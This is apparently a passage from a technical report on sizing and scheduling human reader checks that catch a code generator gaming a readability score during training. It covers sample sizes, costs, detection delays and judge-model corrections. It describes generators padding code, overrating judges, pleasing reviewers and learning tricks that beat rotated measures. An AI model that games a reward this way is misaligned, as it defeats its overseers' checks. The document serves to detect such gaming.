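The correlation between answers from the same reader matters almost as much as the size of the drop. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a check for a ten-point drop would take about 125 reader hours instead of 61. Asking each reader fewer questions reduces the design effect. With four questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the same check takes 38 hours of answering, but the team must recruit 190 readers instead of 102.

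### What the answers cost

Three minutes per answer is realistic for short functions. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026), 44 students read eight Java methods of about 20 lines each. For each method, they answered three questions with checkable answers and rated the difficulty. Most finished the session within 70 minutes, or just under three minutes per checkable answer. *Code Comprehension Confounders* (Wagner and Wyrich, 2021) allowed 12 minutes per method to work out the results of five inputs, or 2.4 minutes per input. Questions about a whole module, or tasks that involve changing code, would take longer.

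Hourly pay depends on who the readers are. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study in which members of the public earned $24.40 an hour for interpreting explanations of AI decisions. At that rate, 61 hours would cost about $1,500. The same hours from professional developers would cost about $6,100, at an assumed $100 an hour. The team also has to write and check the questions, which takes the same time however many readers answer them.

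Some readers will drop out. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on understanding a specialized programming language, which 50 of 63 participants finished. With the same dropout rate, a team would have to recruit about 129 readers to end up with 102. Those experiments were spread over two days, so fewer people should drop out of a single short session.

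### Paired reviews and searches for gamed modules

A paired review needs about 194 independent pairs to detect a true 60% preference for the higher-scoring version with 80% power. It needs about 47 pairs if the true preference is 70%, and 783 if it is 55%. At an assumed five minutes per pair, reviewing 194 pairs takes 16 hours of reviewer time with one reviewer per pair, or 49 hours with three.

Detecting a change in preference takes a separate calculation. To detect the earlier example's fall in reviewers' agreement with the score, from 75% to 45%, the team would need about 38 pairs at each check. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it would need 385 pairs at each check, because both percentages are uncertain.

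A team that wants to know whether any gaming is happening can search for a single clear case. If 5% of modules are gamed and reviewers always recognize one, a random sample of 59 modules has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If reviewers recognize only half of the gamed modules, the team needs a sample of 119 for the same chance of finding one. If reviewers recognize every gamed module but only 1% of modules are gamed, it needs 299.

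False alarms can make such a search misleading. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of good modules, they have a 70% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 59 good modules. The team should confirm any flag by testing new readers on that module and on a version without the suspected padding.

### How real experiments compare

Most comprehension experiments have been smaller than the 102-reader check. The 95 experiments in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* had between 5 and 277 participants, with a median of 34. The median was 61 for journal papers and 26 for conference papers. Recent studies of AI assistance are no larger. Oertel and colleagues, who tested 35 people, cite experiments with 15, 21, 52 and 54 participants. *ChatGPT* (2026), on changing unfamiliar code, had two groups of five. An experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about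 two standard deviations or more.

To compare these studies with a gaming check, we can divide each difference by the standard deviation of people's scores, as researchers often do. By convention, a result of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Under the assumptions above, readers' average scores on 12 questions would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so a ten-point drop would be an effect of 0.56, slightly more than medium.

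Studies with about 20 people often lack the power to detect a medium effect. Broccia and colleagues calculated after the fact that their power to detect one was about 60% in the two experiments with 21 participants and 25% in the one with eight. They note that software engineering studies typically have 10 to 30 participants.

White and colleagues calculated that with 20 students they could detect an effect of about 0.66. Each student answered 12 questions with the AI assistant and 12 without it, so under the same assumptions this corresponds to a difference of about 11 percentage points. The nearly equal scores therefore don't rule out a difference of several points, especially because so many students got full marks.

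Wagner and Wyrich planned for a small effect because even a weak influence of intelligence or personality could distort other experiments. They calculated that they needed 198 participants to detect an effect of 0.2 at 5% significance and 80% power, but 135 took part. The figure of 198 fits a test in which each person provides a single score or difference. Comparing two separate groups would take about 393 people in each, so 198 is too few for a team that tests different readers on each version.

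Research outside programming gives similar numbers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment on whether guidelines help people check a language model's answers. When planning it, the researchers estimated from simulations that 106 participants would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8% in correct answers.

Low statistical power is an old problem in empirical software engineering. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* cites a review that found power well below accepted norms in 103 papers from 1993 to 2002. Every power analysis that the later study found was done after data collection, too late to change the sample size.

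Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 independent answers per version, a difference has to reach about 17 percentage points to be significant. If the true drop is ten points, every significant drop overstates it by at least seven. A team that plans its check around a striking published result may recruit too few readers.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

A check's statistical power determines how far comprehension must fall before the check is likely to detect the drop. The total delay in detection also includes the wait for the next check, which averages half the interval between checks, and the time readers take to complete it, during which training continues.

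In two invented cases, readers initially answer 80% of questions correctly. In the slow case, comprehension falls by 2 points every 100 steps. In the fast case, the generator learns a trick within 100 steps, as some models did in the coding experiments described earlier. Comprehension falls steadily to 60% over those steps and stays there.

The starting plan uses the 61-hour check, which can detect a ten-point drop. The team runs it every 200 steps, and training continues for 200 steps before the results arrive. In the slow case, comprehension takes 500 steps to fall by ten points. The next check starts 100 steps later on average, and its results take 200 more, so they arrive after 800 steps, when comprehension has fallen by 16 points. In the fast case, the ten-point drop takes 50 steps, so the results arrive after 350.

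| Plan | Reader hours per 1,000 steps | Average delay, slow case | Average delay, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 306 | 800 steps | 350 steps |
| Check every 100 steps | 612 | 750 steps | 300 steps |
| Larger sample, detects a 5-point drop | 1,146 | 550 steps | 325 steps |
| Results after 100 steps | 306 | 700 steps | 250 steps |
| Smaller sample, detects a 20-point drop | 84 | 1,300 steps | 400 steps |

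A larger sample helps most when the decline is slow, where it saves 250 steps but takes nearly four times as many reader hours. When the decline is fast, it saves only 25 steps, because the drop soon becomes large enough for even a small check to detect. In the fast case, the 17-hour check takes only 50 steps longer than the 61-hour one and uses about a quarter of the reader hours.

Faster turnaround shortens the delay by 100 steps in both cases without using more reader time. Pausing training until the results arrive would shorten it by 200, to 600 and 150 steps, though the computers might stand idle. More frequent checks shorten it less and double the reader hours.

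These delays are approximate, since a check may detect the decline sooner or later than estimated. In the slow case, the 61-hour check has about a 41% chance of detecting a six-point fall in comprehension. It still has a 20% chance of missing a ten-point fall, and a miss adds another 200 steps to the delay. Testing for a downward trend across all the checks would also use earlier results that weren't significant on their own.

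Training speed can matter more than any of these choices. At about four minutes per step, roughly the pace of the larger model in Deng and colleagues' experiments, 200 steps take 13 hours. If readers take three days to respond, the generator will train for another 1,080 steps in that time. Each reader needs 36 minutes to answer 12 questions, so most of the wait comes from recruiting and scheduling. A team can shorten the delay by booking readers before the checkpoint is ready.

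A delay does less harm if the team releases only versions that have passed a check. The team still loses training time when a check fails, but developers don't have to maintain the padded code. The team can also run automated measures at every checkpoint and call in readers early if those measures diverge. This would help most in the fast case, provided the automated measures don't share the score's weaknesses.

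### Testing both versions on the same readers

The way to gain power that adds the least reader time is usually the design described earlier, in which every reader reads both versions, on different functions, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. If each reader answers six questions about each version, and the correlation of 0.1 applies to all 12 answers, the design effect falls from 2.1 to 0.9. A check for a ten-point drop then takes 44 readers and 26 hours instead of 102 readers and 61 hours.

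*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* found this design in 69 of 94 experiments, but only 45 of the 69 randomized or balanced the task order. Order can clearly affect response times. Arvan and colleagues found that students spent about 16 seconds less on each successive method, with no loss of accuracy. If participants always saw the new version second, it would look easier to read than it was.

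Adding readers can't make up for testing too few functions. If the new version's effect varies between functions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average effect over ten functions has a standard error of 4.7 points, even with unlimited readers. The team could then reliably detect only a drop of about 13 points or more across all the generator's code. With 40 functions, they could detect a drop of about 7 points.

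Many experiments use few pieces of code, and the median in the review was nine snippets. In *GazeCopilot* (2025), Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis had 25 developers each improve three messy snippets, using a different AI assistant for each. The developers understood the code significantly better after using an assistant that drew on their eye movements. But with only three snippets, it's hard to know how far the result applies to other code. A gaming check should spread its questions over as many functions as possible, even if only a few readers see each one.

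Recording how long readers take can provide more information from the same session. Arvan and colleagues asked five experienced engineers to rank the eight methods by difficulty, then compared that ranking with 14 measures from the students. The time students took to predict an output correlated best with the experts' ranking (0.86). Time measures generally did better than accuracy measures, and questions about syntax did worst. This suggests that students can stand in for more expensive readers if the team times the right task. However, the researchers had removed comments that might have helped with the tasks, so they didn't test whether timing students can reveal redundant comments.

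Even when a check measures time, its precision depends on how many measurements each person provides. White and colleagues could detect a 5.9% change in response time with 20 students because each student responded to a vibration every few seconds. Judging by the standard errors in Oertel and colleagues' fault-finding experiment, a study of that size would reliably detect only increases of about 40% or more in the time per fault.

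### Sampling where measures disagree

Gamed code may be easier to find among functions that the readability score rates highly but another measure doesn't. Suppose the two measures disagree in this way about 100 of 1,000 functions. The team reviews a random 50 of these and a random 50 of the other 900, and finds gaming in 20 of the disputed functions and one of the others.

The raw result, 21 out of 100, greatly overstates the problem because the team deliberately oversampled disputed functions. To correct for this, the team must weight each reviewed function by the number of functions it represents, which is 2 for each disputed function (100/50) and 18 for each of the others (900/50). The corrected estimate is (20 × 2 + 1 × 18)/1,000, or 5.8%.

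This method is better at finding examples than at measuring how common gaming is. Its sample of 100 contains 21 gamed functions, while a simple random sample of the same size would contain about six. The standard error of the overall rate falls only from about 2.3 to 1.9 percentage points, because one more gamed function in the larger group would raise the estimate by 1.8 points.

### Looking at results early

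A team can save reader time by stopping once the result is clear, but checking repeatedly for significance increases the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, the risk rises to about 8% with two equally spaced looks at the accumulating data and 14% with five. Sequential tests correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each look.

One standard design with two looks uses a significance threshold of about 2.9% at each. For the 61-hour check, this design takes up to 68 hours, with the first look after 34. If comprehension has fallen by ten points, the team has a 46% chance of stopping at the first look, and the check takes about 52 hours on average. If comprehension hasn't changed, the team will nearly always need the full 68 hours. Sequential testing therefore saves time mainly when comprehension has fallen. The team has to choose the number of looks in advance or use a method designed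 for unlimited looks, which usually needs more answers.

Repeated checks on new versions create a similar risk. Over 20 independent checks with no real decline, the chance of falsely reporting at least one drop is about 40%. Lowering the significance level to 0.25% per check would bring the total risk of a false alarm in either direction back to about 5%, but each check would need 1.9 times as many answers.

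The team could instead collect a second sample only after a check shows a drop. If both samples use the ordinary threshold, the chance of two false alarms is 0.06%. But both samples would detect a real ten-point drop only 64% of the time, so the second sample should be larger than the first.

### Adding a judge's scores

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated predictions with a small number of human answers. Suppose a language model predicts that readers would answer 85% of questions correctly, on average, across 2,000 functions. The team then tests readers on a random 50 of these. The model predicted 84% for this sample, but readers got 74% right. The predictions were ten points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 functions is 75%.

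The correction removes the judge's average bias, but the number of human answers it saves depends on how well the judge predicts which answers will be wrong. If the judge's predictions vary as much as the human answers and their correlation with those answers is below 0.5, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the human answers alone. A refined version gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. With plenty of predictions and the best weight, it reduces the number of human answers needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation.

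Current evidence suggests that the savings in reader time would be small. The language models that Ouédraogo and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings of Java code, which would reduce the number of answers needed from 290 to 272. The best combined models in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment had a correlation of 0.37, which would reduce it to 251. The language models' correlation for Python was close to zero, so they would save almost nothing there. A judge would need a correlation of about 0.7 to halve the reader time, and individual answers are harder to predict than average ratings.

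Gaming can also make the judge less accurate during training. If the generator learns to write code that the judge overrates, the judge's scores will rise while readers' answers stay the same or get worse. The correction can account for this only if the team collects new human answers for each version. Reusing the ten-point correction from an earlier check could hide the decline the team is looking for.

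### The four protocols compared

The reader hours below use the same assumed inputs as before, including three minutes per answer and five minutes per paired review.

| Protocol | What it detects | Cost | Delay | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension tasks | A fall in what readers can answer or do | For a 10-point drop, 26 reader hours if each reader tests both versions, 61 if not | Time for the drop to grow, the wait for the next check, and hours or days for readers to respond | Readers get used to the questions, and repeated results start to guide tuning |
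| Paired reviews | A score that no longer matches reviewers' preferences | 16 reviewer hours to tell a 60% preference from 50%, with one reviewer per pair | Similar to comprehension tasks, but each review needs less preparation | Reviewers learn to recognize the generator's style, and a generator rewarded for their choices can learn to please them |
| Undisclosed measures | Gains in the rewarded score that don't carry over to a different measure | Little or no reader time per automated check, plus reader tests to confirm that the measure tracks comprehension | Up to one check interval once the problem is large enough to register, with results in minutes or hours | Each result used for tuning reveals something about the measure |
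| Rotated measures | Nothing directly, though they can make a single criterion harder to game | No reader time per training step, but each new measure needs calibration and testing | Acts during training, so a separate held-out check must detect any remaining gaming | The generator learns tricks that work on most measures in the pool |
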